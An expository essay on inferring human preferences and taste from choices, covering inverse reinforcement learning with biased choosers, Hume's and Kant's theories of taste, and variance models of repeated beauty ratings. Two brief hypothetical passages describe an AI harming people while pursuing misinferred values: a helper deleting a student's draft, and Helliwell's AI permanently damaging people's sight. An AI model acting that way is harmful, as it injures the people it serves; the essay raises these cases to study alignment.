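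Ignorance can explain the same routes. Beth may have wanted noodles most, found the noodle shop closed, and settled for the café. Alice may have wanted a doughnut from the start and not known about the nearer branch. Anyone ordering lunch for Alice would need to know which explanation is right, because she prefers the café if she gave in to temptation and doughnuts if she was ignorant.

Evans and colleagues weighed these explanations using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence:

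P(θ | route) ∝ P(route | θ) × P(θ)

Here θ is a full description of a possible person: how much they value each restaurant, what they believe is open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how noisy their choices are. The prior, P(θ), is the probability of that description before anyone sees the route. The researchers treated all values within set ranges as equally likely. For each possible person, they used the logit formula at every step to calculate the probability of the observed route. They multiplied this probability by the prior and rescaled the results to add up to 1.

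Suppose Beth would take the detour 80% of the time if she wanted noodles and 40% of the time if she feared temptation. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing her take the detour makes the first twice as likely as the second. If she takes it again at another lunch, knowing that the noodle shop has closed, she can't be doing it for the noodles.

But however many of Alice's lunches we observed, we couldn't show that eating the doughnut was a mistake. The model treats the café as her real preference because it compares the two meals without discounting. Someone could instead argue that her real preference was the doughnut, because she wanted it more when she was standing outside the shop.

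### How people explained the same routes

Because Alice is fictional, the researchers could not ask her what she wanted. They instead compared the model's conclusions with those of people who saw the same routes. They assumed that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's route or Beth's after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They knew that the person on the map had accurate information, and they rated four explanations of the route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks.

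In the second experiment, people saw no earlier trips and weren't told what Alice or Beth knew. The researchers asked 31 people to explain Alice's route in their own words and 40 to explain Beth's. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three the model ranked highest. False beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking the second doughnut branch better, came ahead of temptation. Temptation does worse in the model here because it explains the routes only within a narrow range of values.

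The third experiment tested whether people just count choices. Fifty people saw three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. Counting suggests a preference for doughnuts, as does a model without temptation. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants agreed. The researchers call this a majority, but its margin of error of 7 points includes an even split. The result is weak evidence that most people infer a preference for the café, but it shows that people do more than count, since many participants gave the single detour more weight than the two doughnut trips.

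Such agreement also shows only that the model's assumptions about temptation match those of its human judges. Evans and colleagues called finding another standard a priority for later work.

### When the observer has the wrong model

In 2017, machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Evans wrote a blog post on how inference fails when the observer misunderstands the chooser. In one of their examples, a student has nine days to write a paper. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort on any day, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. A perfectly rational student would write the paper on the first day or never, because waiting only reduces the reward.

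Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer that assumes the student is rational apart from random noise. After the student has put off the paper for six days, this observer is very confident that the student doesn't care about it. When the student writes the paper on the last day, its estimate of how much the student cares returns to roughly where it began, because the only remaining explanation is that the student acts almost at random. A second observer, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that the student doesn't care.

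Misjudging what people know has similar effects. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they enjoy walking. The observer may also conclude that someone who keeps forgetting their password likes resetting it.

A model that predicts choices well can still contain such errors. Suppose that someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a better theory with a small flaw could easily score lower. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the better theory to predict the details more accurately, because the way people work shows what they are working towards. But they note that this kind of argument has failed before, when models of language that ignored the tree structure of grammar predicted the next word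 better than models built around it.

Their hardest case is Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he would do in a wide range of situations, but most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it. More data about his behaviour wouldn't help. One possible remedy is to look at what people choose after careful thought, advice or a trial period, assuming these choices better reflect their values.

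Evans and Stuhlmüller had already moved in this direction. Kumar describes a project with David Krueger called "Predicting Expensive Human Judgments from Cheap Signals". Because careful deliberation takes people a long time, the project aimed to train a system on evidence that is quick and easy to collect, and have it predict the judgement a person would reach after thinking properly. Evans lists a 2018 report by a larger team on predicting such judgements. He also lists a second grant with Stuhlmüller, of $225,000 for 2018–2021, on amplifying human thinking.

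Neither list includes a joint project on aesthetic judgement. The nearest entry is a 2019 paper on neural networks as a model for understanding and creating art, which Evans wrote alone. Later papers from other groups don't study aesthetic judgement either, although taste appears in their examples. Steinhardt and Evans mention people choosing their favourite photos as a task where an observer can safely assume the chooser has full knowledge, since everything relevant is on display. That assumption is less safe if the chooser also cares who took the photo.

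### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues at Berkeley tried to have a computer learn human biases, because nobody has a complete list of them. Their motivating example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student was overoptimistic, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

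The researchers trained a neural network to act as the chooser's planner. Because of the impossibility theorem, they needed a further assumption, and they tried two. In the first method, the observer knows what the chooser wants in some tasks, learns the planner from those, and uses it to infer values in the rest. In the second, the observer knows none of the values but assumes the chooser is fairly competent, so the network starts out as a good planner. The computer then adjusts the planner and the values together to fit the behaviour.

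They tested both methods on simulated choosers moving around random maps, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some choosers were naive or sophisticated about temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some were over- or underconfident that their moves would succeed. They tested each type, and an unbiased chooser, with and without noise. The scores below are the share of the maximum reward that a helper would earn by acting on the inferred values. The last column is for an exact planning algorithm that uses no neural network and assumes the chooser plans well.

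| Simulated chooser | Network, assumes perfect planning | Network, assumes noisy planning | Network, learns from known values | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, no noise | 87% | 74% | 87% | 98% |
| Naive, no noise | 86% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
| Unbiased, noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 72% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one. The second method, which used no known values, averaged 86% of the possible reward. But the neural networks planned imprecisely. With an unbiased, noiseless chooser, the exact planner earned 98% and the learning methods between 86 and 89%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of precision far outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

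Their full results are more mixed. The exact planner beat the first learning method for all five noise-free biased choosers, even though it ignored their biases. But it did very badly with some of the noisy ones, and its average was lower. An exact planner that allowed for noise might have done well with both groups. The maps also made the task easier, since a helper who finds the best square can stay there.

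When the researchers removed the assumption of competence from the second method, its score dropped to about 3%. We would expect this from the theorem, because nothing in the method then favored the true values over their opposites.

The first method needs tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants, and sport provides some. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server wants to win the game, then used the direction of each serve to infer what the player believed about the chances of winning. It is hard to think of an equivalent for paintings, because the observer would need some choices where the visitor's taste was already known, and would have to take the visitor's word for it or infer it from other choices.

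### Choosers who are still learning

People may also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries many film genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. The Berkeley team, which includes Stuart Russell, modeled such a learner in two ways and proved what an observer can infer from the choices alone under each model.

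The first model assumes only that the viewer improves, so that the average enjoyment lost by not always watching the best genre shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the favourite by guessing whichever genre the viewer picked last. The observer isn't guaranteed to learn anything more, because a viewer who watches a thriller every night doesn't show how much they like the other genres.

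In the second model, the viewer chooses by the logit formula, using estimates of how enjoyable each genre is that gradually approach the truth. The observer can recover the value of every genre, up to a constant, by counting all the choices so far and applying the formula in reverse, because the early mistakes matter less and less. For example, a viewer might pick between thrillers and comedies at random for 20 evenings and then pick thrillers 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true gap in value of about 1. The observer would estimate the gap at 0.88 after 200 evenings and at 0.98 after 2,000.

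This requires the observer to know how noisy the viewer's choices are, and the viewer to have tried every genre. It also requires that watching a genre not change how much the viewer likes it. If watching thrillers made the viewer like them, the early choices weren't mistakes, and there is no single set of values for the estimate to approach. The researchers don't claim to cover that case, but it may be common with art.

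### Foresight that changes with the situation

Most of the tests so far used simulated choosers or invented stories. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used recorded behaviour from 52 people crossing a road on foot in one simulator and 47 people overtaking cars on a highway in another. Standard methods assume that people consider all the future consequences of each action. Their model lets how far ahead people look vary with the situation, for example less far when a car is close.

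Their method learns one reward function and several planners, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps. Another network uses the current situation to estimate how much weight to give each planner. The table shows how often each method's top guess matched what people did in road layouts or traffic scenarios that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
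|---|---|---|
| Standard, unlimited foresight | 55% | 63% |
| One fixed distance | 61% | 65% |
| Distance varies between attempts | 62% | 68% |
| Distance varies with the situation | 65% | 72% |
| Copying behaviour, with no reward function | 69% | 79% |

Most of the gain in the crossing task came from simply limiting foresight, and varying the limit added a few points in both tasks. Simple copying still predicted best, as expected, since it was trained only to predict.

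The better planner changed the inferred values less than these figures might suggest. Rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, close to the correlations Kim and colleagues found between two runs of either method. With both methods, what people seemed to want sometimes differed from what they did. In all ten kinds of situation examined in the crossing task, the inferred reward favoured stepping forward over standing still, though participants stood still more often in six of them.

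Kim and colleagues did not measure participants' foresight directly, so they compared the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. People whose inferred foresight varied less tended to be more anxious, but the link was modest and not statistically significant after accounting for performance. In the highway task, the measure of how foresight changed near other cars varied considerably between training runs. The researchers suggest putting people under time pressure to see whether their inferred foresight falls, which would be a stronger test.

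### Why routes are easier than taste

The largest success of inverse reinforcement learning didn't depend on a detailed model of human bias. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred what travellers value from the 110 million trips mentioned earlier. They knew the predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and type of each of the road network's roughly 200 million segments. To keep the computation manageable, they modelled travellers as planning noisily for the first few steps and then taking the best remaining route.

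The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is a relative increase in how often the suggested route exactly matches the one people took (Barnes, 2023, *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*). For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For scooters and other two-wheelers, it rose from about 45% to 56% in the metropolitan areas the researchers tested. Suggesting the quickest route matched only 39% of car journeys, so drivers care about more than time.

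An exact match is a demanding standard, but it measures prediction, not satisfaction. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions. Some independent evidence still suggested that the inferred values were useful. In Nottingham, the app had been sending drivers around a road with a large gate. Drivers regularly used the road anyway, the method learned to favour it, and the gate turned out to be almost never closed. Barnes also reports improvements in live experiments with users.

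Routes suit this kind of inference because the observer already knows each trip's destination and has a map that shows the alternatives and where each turn leads. Time, distance and road surface matter to almost everyone, so a preference learned from one driver's trips helps to predict another's. Barnes and colleagues could therefore pool data from millions of people and let the values vary only by region.

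Nobody has a comparable list of the features that make a painting worth looking at, and pooling data from museum visitors could hide firm disagreements among them. If a visitor ignores a famous portrait, an observer can't find out why by inspecting a physical obstacle such as a gate.

Taste is easier to infer in one respect, because choosing a picture to look at takes little planning, so short foresight and steep discounting hardly matter. These projects put much work into modeling those two biases, but their models leave out the labels, fame and hanging positions that can sway a museum visitor.

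## What an aesthetic judgement claims beyond liking

An observer inferring someone's taste has to decide what to infer. Someone who picks one of two paintings may like it more at that moment, expect to like it more after a year on the wall, or think it is the better painting. When these reasons favor different paintings, an observer who sees only the choice can't tell which reason the person based the choice on.

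Current liking is what a person enjoys at the time. Informed liking is what they would enjoy after getting to know the works and thinking about them. It resembles the ideal preferences described in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), which are the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. An aesthetic judgement is a verdict on how good the work is.

Suppose a museum visitor buys a postcard of a kitten in a basket, loves looking at it, and thinks it is terrible art. The same visitor thinks Holbein's Madonna is superb but finds it dull. The visitor also finds a large abstract painting near the café ugly, but after walking past it every week for a year, starts coming to the museum to see it.

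| Case | Likes it now | Would like it after familiarity and reflection | Judges it good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty pleasure: the postcard | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Masterpiece admired but not enjoyed: the Madonna | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Acquired taste: the abstract painting, at first sight | No | Yes | Probably not yet |

People's ratings of liking and beauty barely differ, so cases like the postcard and the Madonna may be rare. But the ratings may be similar because people who give one right after the other don't bother to separate them.

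The right target for inference depends on the purpose. A friend buying a card to cheer the visitor up should go by current liking, while one buying a picture for the visitor's living room should go by informed liking. A jury awarding a prize needs aesthetic judgements. The visitor's picks can't show which target is right, so choosing one requires another normative assumption.

Informed liking is the hardest to observe, because most people never spend a year getting to know most pictures. Even with the abstract painting, it isn't clear whether the visitor learned to see something in it or just got used to it. If people can get used to almost anything, what the visitor comes to like depends partly on which painting happens to hang near the café.

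### Hume's good critics

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), asked how one person's taste can be better than another's if beauty exists only in the mind. He took seriously the view that no feeling can be mistaken. On this view, an opinion about a mountain's height can be wrong because the mountain has a height, but pleasure in a poem doesn't describe anything outside itself. Readers can therefore respond to the same poem differently and all be right.

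Hume thought that common sense also rejects this view when two works differ greatly in quality. He wrote that ranking the poet John Ogilby equal to Milton is like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He thought it just as absurd to rank John Bunyan equal to the essayist Joseph Addison, but Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* now has far more readers than anything by Addison. Educated people can agree confidently about a writer and still fail to predict what later readers will admire.

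Hume's solution was that some qualities naturally please people, but many things can stop a person from feeling that pleasure. A man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate, and a reader may likewise fail to enjoy a good poem because they are in a hurry, know too few poems or have a grudge against the poet. Good critics are free of such obstacles, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. Hume gave five marks for recognising these critics.

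| Mark of a good critic | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Delicacy, the ability to notice fine details | The critic responds only to the most obvious qualities |
| Practice in the art form | The verdict is confused and hesitant |
| Comparison with other works | The critic admires trivial beauties |
| Freedom from prejudice | Feelings about the author, or about a foreign age or nation, distort the response |
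| Good sense | The critic misses the work's design and reasoning |

Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other calls it good apart from a slight taste of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

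The key proves that the two men noticed something real that everyone else had missed, but not that the leather made the wine worse. A drinker who noticed the leather and enjoyed it would have an equally delicate palate, and nothing in the cask could settle his disagreement with the two men.

Hume thought general rules could serve as evidence in disputes about art. People find these rules by observing what has pleased readers in many countries and centuries. Suppose a critic dismisses a poem. An opponent can state a rule, show the critic other poems in which the critic already feels its effect, and then show that it applies to this poem too. The critic must then admit to having missed something. Because this argument starts from the critic's own pleasures, it could show that the critic would like the poem if they were better informed. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's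 Aesthetics* points out that Hume never gives a clear example of such a rule, and that knowing one wouldn't make anyone feel the pleasure.

Hume also set conditions for a fair test of a work: a calm mind, full attention, and a suitable time and place. A work needs more than one reading, because the first is hurried and confused, and because some showy works please at first but soon become tiresome. A person's first pick can therefore mislead by favouring a work they will soon tire of or passing over one that would have grown on them.

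Hume didn't expect even good critics to agree on everything. A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He thought differences that come from age, temperament or the customs of one's country were blameless, and that no standard could settle them. It may be hard to tell a blameless difference from a lack of practice, because either way one reader enjoys a poem that another doesn't.

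### Kant's demand for agreement

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), distinguished liking something from judging it beautiful. Someone who says that Canary wine is agreeable will accept the correction "agreeable to me", but Kant thought it would be ridiculous to call a building or a poem "beautiful for me". Someone who calls a building or a poem beautiful claims to speak for everyone and faults those who disagree.

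A visitor who calls the Madonna beautiful demands that others agree but doesn't predict that they will, and may know that most people prefer kittens. Wide agreement also doesn't make something agreeable beautiful. Kant describes a host who knows how to please every guest. The host's rules are reliable, but they are generalisations from experience, and a guest who dislikes the food has made no mistake.

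Kant justified the demand that others agree by the source of the pleasure. Pleasure in wine depends on the drinker's palate, and pleasure in owning a painting depends on wanting to own it. Pleasure in beauty, he argued, comes instead from a free play of imagination and understanding, in which a thing engages both abilities without our having to fit it under a definite concept. Everyone needs these abilities to know anything, so everyone should be able to feel the same pleasure. The last step is doubtful, because different things could engage these abilities in different people.

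Kant also denied that other people's verdicts can prove that something is beautiful. Even if a hundred people praise a poem, a reader who dislikes it has no proof of its beauty, though he may pretend to agree or wonder whether he has read enough poetry. Critics' rules can't prove it either, just as a list of good ingredients can't prove that a dish tastes good. In another of Kant's examples, a young poet keeps believing that his poem is beautiful although the public and his friends reject it. He changes his mind only later, when practice has sharpened his judgement. Until then he may go along with popular taste because he wants recognition, and an observer who inferred his taste from those choices would get it wrong.

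People can also be wrong about what kind of judgement they are making. Kant thought they often fail to set their private likings aside. A visitor might sincerely call a portrait beautiful because it looks like a favourite aunt. So even someone who answers "Is it beautiful?" honestly may only be reporting whether they like it.

### How to identify good critics

Hume's account can look circular. If critics are good because they admire Milton, their admiration can't show that Milton is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, earlier commentators tended to make this objection, while more recent ones see a regress. We can use Hume's five marks of a good critic without asking which works a critic admires, but someone has to judge whether the critic is delicate enough or has made the right comparisons, and we need a reason to trust that person too.

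Hume replied that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about using evidence. His reply works better for some marks than for others. We can count the paintings a critic has studied, and test delicacy by asking the critic to tell a painting from a slightly altered copy. Hiding the artist's name tests for one kind of prejudice. It is harder to think of a test for good sense that doesn't rely on the tester's own taste.

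Works that have lasted offer a way out of the circle. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and in the Paris and London of Hume's day, so the prejudices of a single period can't explain the admiration. *Does "Great" Art Exist?* (Zahrádka, 2014), a critique of the artistic canon, mentions all-time film charts as another supposed sign that this test of time works. But the test can't be applied to a new painting, and it can't fairly assess works that nobody preserved. Later readers' admiration isn't fully independent either, because schools teach the works that earlier generations admired.

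### Why anyone should care what critics enjoy

Even if good critics exist, someone who enjoys kitten postcards may reasonably ask why the critics' pleasures should matter to them. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. On his view, as Riggle (2013) summarises it in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, masterpieces are works that have stood the test of time, and ideal critics are people who can fully appreciate them. A work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give such critics rewarding experiences, so anyone who wants those experiences has a reason to train their taste.

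On this view, a critic's verdict is also a prediction of what other people would like if they were informed. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste*, which draws on Levinson, goes further and claims that we want a standard of taste so that we can predict which works will please us most.

Such a prediction can fail, because critics may have been unusually responsive to art from the start, and others might not enjoy the same works after the same training. Training can also take away pleasure. Hume observed that inferior work gives pain to someone used to the best, so a visitor who learned to love the Madonna might stop enjoying the postcard.

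Levinson also worried that people with perfect taste would all prefer the same works and so lose part of what makes them individuals. He replied that they would still have different histories, different experiences of the same work, and different preferences among equally good works. Riggle finds these replies inadequate because a person's history isn't a preference, and critics who rank everything alike probably have similar experiences too. Riggle also doubts that choosing between equally good works reveals much about someone's personality. Those choices would still be useful to someone studying taste, because a difference in quality couldn't explain them.

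### Taste and social class

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that taste marks social class. In French surveys from the 1960s, he found that preferences followed education and occupation. Manual workers often chose *The Blue Danube* among their favourite pieces of music, while artists and university teachers more often chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Bourdieu held that people absorb such tastes at home and at school, and that these tastes then help set classes apart. He saw Kant's detached attention to beauty as a habit of people who are free to ignore practical needs.

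Hume's essay gives this charge some support, since his example of someone who would admire the crudest painting is "a peasant or Indian". Arielli (2024) makes a related point about kitsch in *Made by and for humans?*. The same picture can strike one person as beautiful and another as bad taste, so a model of such judgements has to take account of the judge's culture and social position.

A defender of Hume can reply that the origin of a taste doesn't settle whether it is sound. If only rich families teach their children to notice iron in wine, the iron is still there. But this reply works better for what people notice than for what they value, since even finding the key in the cask couldn't show that leather spoils wine. Bourdieu's surveys make agreement among critics weaker evidence of sound taste, because agreement among ten critics who went to the same schools counts for less than agreement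 among ten people from different backgrounds. The surveys don't show that class explains all of anyone's taste.

### What each view implies about evidence

These views lead to different ways of using a record of people's choices. The first row of the table is the view that Hume started from and rejected.

| View | Whose choices count | Under what conditions | Can a majority be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
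| No feeling is mistaken | Each person's, for that person only | Any in which the choice reflects the feeling | No |
| Hume | Good critics', over generations | Calm, attentive and repeated viewing, with other works for comparison | Yes, at least for a time |
| Kant | Nobody's choices can prove beauty | People look for themselves and set their private wants aside | Yes, however large it is |
| Levinson | Those of people who fully appreciate lasting masterpieces | After long training | Yes, about which works would reward them most |
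| Bourdieu | Everyone's, as evidence of their background | Alongside records of education and occupation | There is no neutral standard to judge it by |

Levinson's view is the easiest to test. Researchers could teach a randomly chosen group of visitors who prefer the postcard about painting for a year, and see whether more of them come to prefer the Madonna than in an untaught group. If more did, that would support Levinson's prediction, but Bourdieu could reply that the lessons had taught them the taste of another class. Knowing which picture they kept at home when nobody else would see it would help decide between the two explanations.

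### Preferences as a stand-in for values

AI researchers face the same choice of target when they train systems on people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that "preference" can mean a tendency to choose something, a liking for it, or an overall judgement in its favour. They argue that preferences in any of these senses are a poor substitute for values, because preferences leave out people's reasons. Saying that someone prefers a painting tells us only that they rank it above the alternatives, whereas calling it beautiful also partly describes it, which is why philosophers call beauty a "thick" concept.

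Knowing the reasons for a choice helps an observer predict new ones. Suppose two visitors pick a painting of the Madonna over a portrait, one for its calm colours and the other for its religious subject. If they then choose between a calm landscape and a garish Madonna, they will probably differ, but nobody could predict this from their first picks alone.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option separately by several standards, such as beauty or humour, then weighs these evaluations against one another as far as possible, and acts on the result. Sometimes the weighing fails, and the person neither prefers one option nor values them equally. A visitor might be unable to rank a tragic painting against a funny one. If an experimenter insists on an answer, the visitor will still pick a painting, and the data will show a preference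 the visitor doesn't have.

They concede that choices alone may not contain enough information to recover the standards people use. Language models might help, because they have learned from text how people use evaluative words. But people's descriptions of their tastes may be inaccurate or meant to impress. The argument shows that preferences leave out something important, but it doesn't show that researchers can reliably recover it.

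Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also give more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought, and would treat preferences as what people would choose if they were more reflective and informed, which is close to informed liking. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit each system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. A system that helps people decorate their homes could then follow different standards from one that helps judge a prize.

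### Whether AI should share people's taste

Helliwell argues in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem* (2024) that we shouldn't want AI to share all of our aesthetic values. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *The Art of Misalignment*, Helliwell explains that a system that gave people exactly what they thought they wanted would miss the chance to produce something like Van Gogh's paintings, whose value people recognised only later. A system can't learn a value from people's preferences or behaviour if they don't yet recognise it.

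Helliwell's example of a possible new value is the weirdness of some AI images, such as hands with extra fingers or faces with features in the wrong places. Some artists have deliberately pursued these effects, which come from mistakes that a human artist wouldn't make. AI systems may also respond to different features than people do. Some have sorted images more by texture than by shape, whereas people do the reverse.

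The podcast's hosts suggest that original art may satisfy old values, such as beauty, in unfamiliar ways, so a system aligned with those deeper values could have produced it. Helliwell would accept this if a system could find such values, but doesn't see how it could when people are unaware of them.

The Van Gogh example depends on the early public having been wrong, or at least on its current liking having differed from its informed liking. It is therefore a stronger argument against aligning AI with current liking than with informed liking. Unpopularity is also a poor guide to quality, because most unpopular artists stayed unpopular. A system that ignored people's taste would still need some way to decide which strange pictures were worth making.

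Helliwell agrees with the philosopher Martin Peterson that AI should share some but not all human values, and doesn't think aesthetic originality excuses harm. In one of Helliwell's thought experiments, an AI system learns that people enjoy restaurants where they eat in the dark, because losing one sense can sharpen the others. It then permanently damages their sight to create a similar but more lasting experience.

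## Repeated ratings: separating shared taste, personal taste and noise

Psychologists measure how far people agree about beauty by asking them to rate the same pictures twice. Ratings give more information than a choice between two pictures because they also show roughly how much the person likes each one. Each rating combines shared taste, which depends on the picture and is common to all raters, with personal taste, which is a particular rater's stable response to a particular picture. It also includes noise and the rater's habit of giving high or low numbers.

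### Why one round of ratings is not enough

Suppose visitors rate every painting in a museum from 1 to 7. A Madonna gets 4 on average, and one visitor usually rates paintings half a point higher than other people do, so we would expect this visitor to give it 4.5. The visitor gives it 6. The extra 1.5 points may come from a lasting fondness for the Madonna or just from a good mood at that moment. We can't tell which from one round of ratings, because each visitor rates each painting only once.

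If the visitor comes back a week later and again gives the Madonna about 1.5 points more than expected, a lasting fondness becomes the likelier explanation. Two ratings can match by luck, but luck averages out over thousands of combinations of rater and painting. Noise in the first week has no connection with noise in the second, so the two weeks' surpluses rise and fall together only to the extent that people have stable likes and dislikes. Researchers can therefore estimate the variance of personal taste from how far the surpluses vary together, and treat what remains as noise. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.)

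The full model splits each rating into these parts:

rating = overall average + item + rater + (rater × item) + session effects + error

The item part is how far a painting's average rating is above or below the average for all paintings, and its variance measures shared taste. The rater part is how generously someone rates overall. The rater × item part is the stable surplus, such as the visitor's 1.5 points, and its variance measures personal taste. Session effects are changes between the two rounds that affect everyone's ratings, all of one person's ratings, or all ratings of one painting. Error is any other variation that doesn't repeat between rounds.

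### The beholder index

Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, used this method to test the proverb that beauty is in the eye of the beholder. The resulting "beholder index" is the share of stable taste that is personal. It runs from 0, when all stable differences in ratings are shared, to 1, when they are all personal, and it leaves noise out. It has two versions, where V stands for variance:

bi₁ = V(rater × item) / [V(rater × item) + V(item)]

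bi₂ = [V(rater × item) + V(rater)] / [V(rater × item) + V(rater) + V(item)]

bi₁ and bi₂ differ in how they treat raters who give high or low ratings overall. Suppose three faces get average ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and Jessica always rates them 1, 2 and 3. She puts them in the same order as the average rater. If she just uses lower numbers, bi₁ correctly leaves out the difference. But if she finds all three people less attractive than others do, and would rather stay home than date the middle one, the difference is part of her taste and bi₂ correctly includes it.

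To test whether students who gave lower ratings liked the faces less, Hönekopp examined how long 100 students looked at each face before rating it. People looked longer at attractive faces, and students who gave lower ratings overall tended to look for less time. The correlations were only 0.23 to 0.31, but they suggest that some low raters like the faces less. The best estimate therefore probably lies between bi₁ and bi₂. In Hönekopp's three experiments on faces, bi₁ was between 0.44 and 0.56 and bi₂ between 0.57 and 0.65, so personal and shared taste mattered about equally.

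### Abstract paintings and faces

Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the same method to art. Ninety-five women, mostly psychology students in Vienna, rated 100 abstract paintings for liking and 100 men's faces for attractiveness. They first saw each picture for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, then saw it again for five seconds and rated it from 1 to 7. They repeated the procedure a week later. The researchers randomly assigned the women to two groups, asking one to follow their own taste and the other to judge what people in general would like. The table gives the variances for the women who followed their own taste, with percentages of the total.

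| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Item (shared taste) | 0.460 (15.9%) | 1.179 (44.7%) |
| Rater × item (personal taste) | 1.342 (46.5%) | 0.677 (25.7%) |
| Rater | 0.380 (13.2%) | 0.260 (9.9%) |
| All session effects | 0.051 (1.8%) | 0.040 (1.5%) |
| Error (noise) | 0.653 (22.6%) | 0.480 (18.2%) |

For the paintings, bi₁ is 1.342 / (1.342 + 0.460), or about 0.74. For the faces, it is 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179), or about 0.36. If we count generosity as taste, the figures rise to 0.79 and 0.44. About three quarters of the women's stable taste in abstract paintings was personal, compared with about two fifths of their taste in faces. Personal taste made up a little under half of all the variation in the ratings of paintings, because that total also includes noise and generosity.

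From the first week's ratings alone, the researchers could have estimated only the combined variance of personal taste and error, which was about 2.0 for the paintings.

Leder and colleagues gave no margins of error for the index because they knew of no adequate way to calculate them. But the gap between paintings and faces is large, and their figure for faces is almost the same as the 0.37 Hönekopp found for women rating men.

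The women who judged what other people would like had a bi₁ of 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. Compared with the own-taste group, the shared part of their ratings was larger for faces. For paintings it was almost the same, at 0.453, and the error was larger. The women seem to have had a common idea of which faces others find attractive, but hardly any common idea of which abstract paintings others like. Perhaps there is little general taste in abstract art, or perhaps the women had too little experience of it.

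The index measures stable disagreement, whatever causes it. The researchers had told the women in this group to set their own taste aside, yet about two thirds of the stable variation in their ratings of paintings still depended on the particular combination of woman and painting. The women may have slipped back into their own taste, or they may have held different opinions about other people's taste and kept them for a week.

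### Correcting agreement for noise

Two people with identical taste would still give somewhat different ratings, because each rating contains noise. How well people agree with themselves therefore limits how well they can agree with one another, as Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie point out in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* (2018). Hönekopp imagines an extreme case in which any two people's ratings correlate at only 0.40, but each person's ratings also correlate at 0.40 with their own ratings a week later. They agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, so all their stable taste is shared.

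The standard correction divides the correlation between two people by the square root of the product of their retest correlations. If everyone is equally consistent, this simplifies to:

agreement in stable taste = correlation between raters / retest correlation

In Vienna, different women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.20 on average, and the same woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71. Dividing 0.20 by 0.71 to correct for noise gives an agreement of about 0.28, which is still far below 1, so noise explains only a little of the disagreement about paintings. For faces, the correlations between raters were 0.48 to 0.58 and the retest correlation was 0.80, so the corrected agreement was about 0.66.

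These results are close to the shared portions of taste that the beholder index implies, 0.26 for paintings and 0.64 for faces, because the two methods are nearly the same calculation. If we ignore the tiny session effects, the correlation between two raters in the model is the item variance divided by the sum of the item, personal and error variances. For the paintings, this is 0.460 / 2.455, or 0.19. The retest correlation adds the personal variance to the numerator, which gives 1.802 / 2.455, or 0.73. Dividing the first correlation by the second gives 0.460 / 1.802, which is exactly 1 − bi₁. The published correlations give a slightly different answer partly because they cover both groups of women.

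The retest correlation also limits how well anyone could predict a person's next rating, however much they knew about that person's taste.

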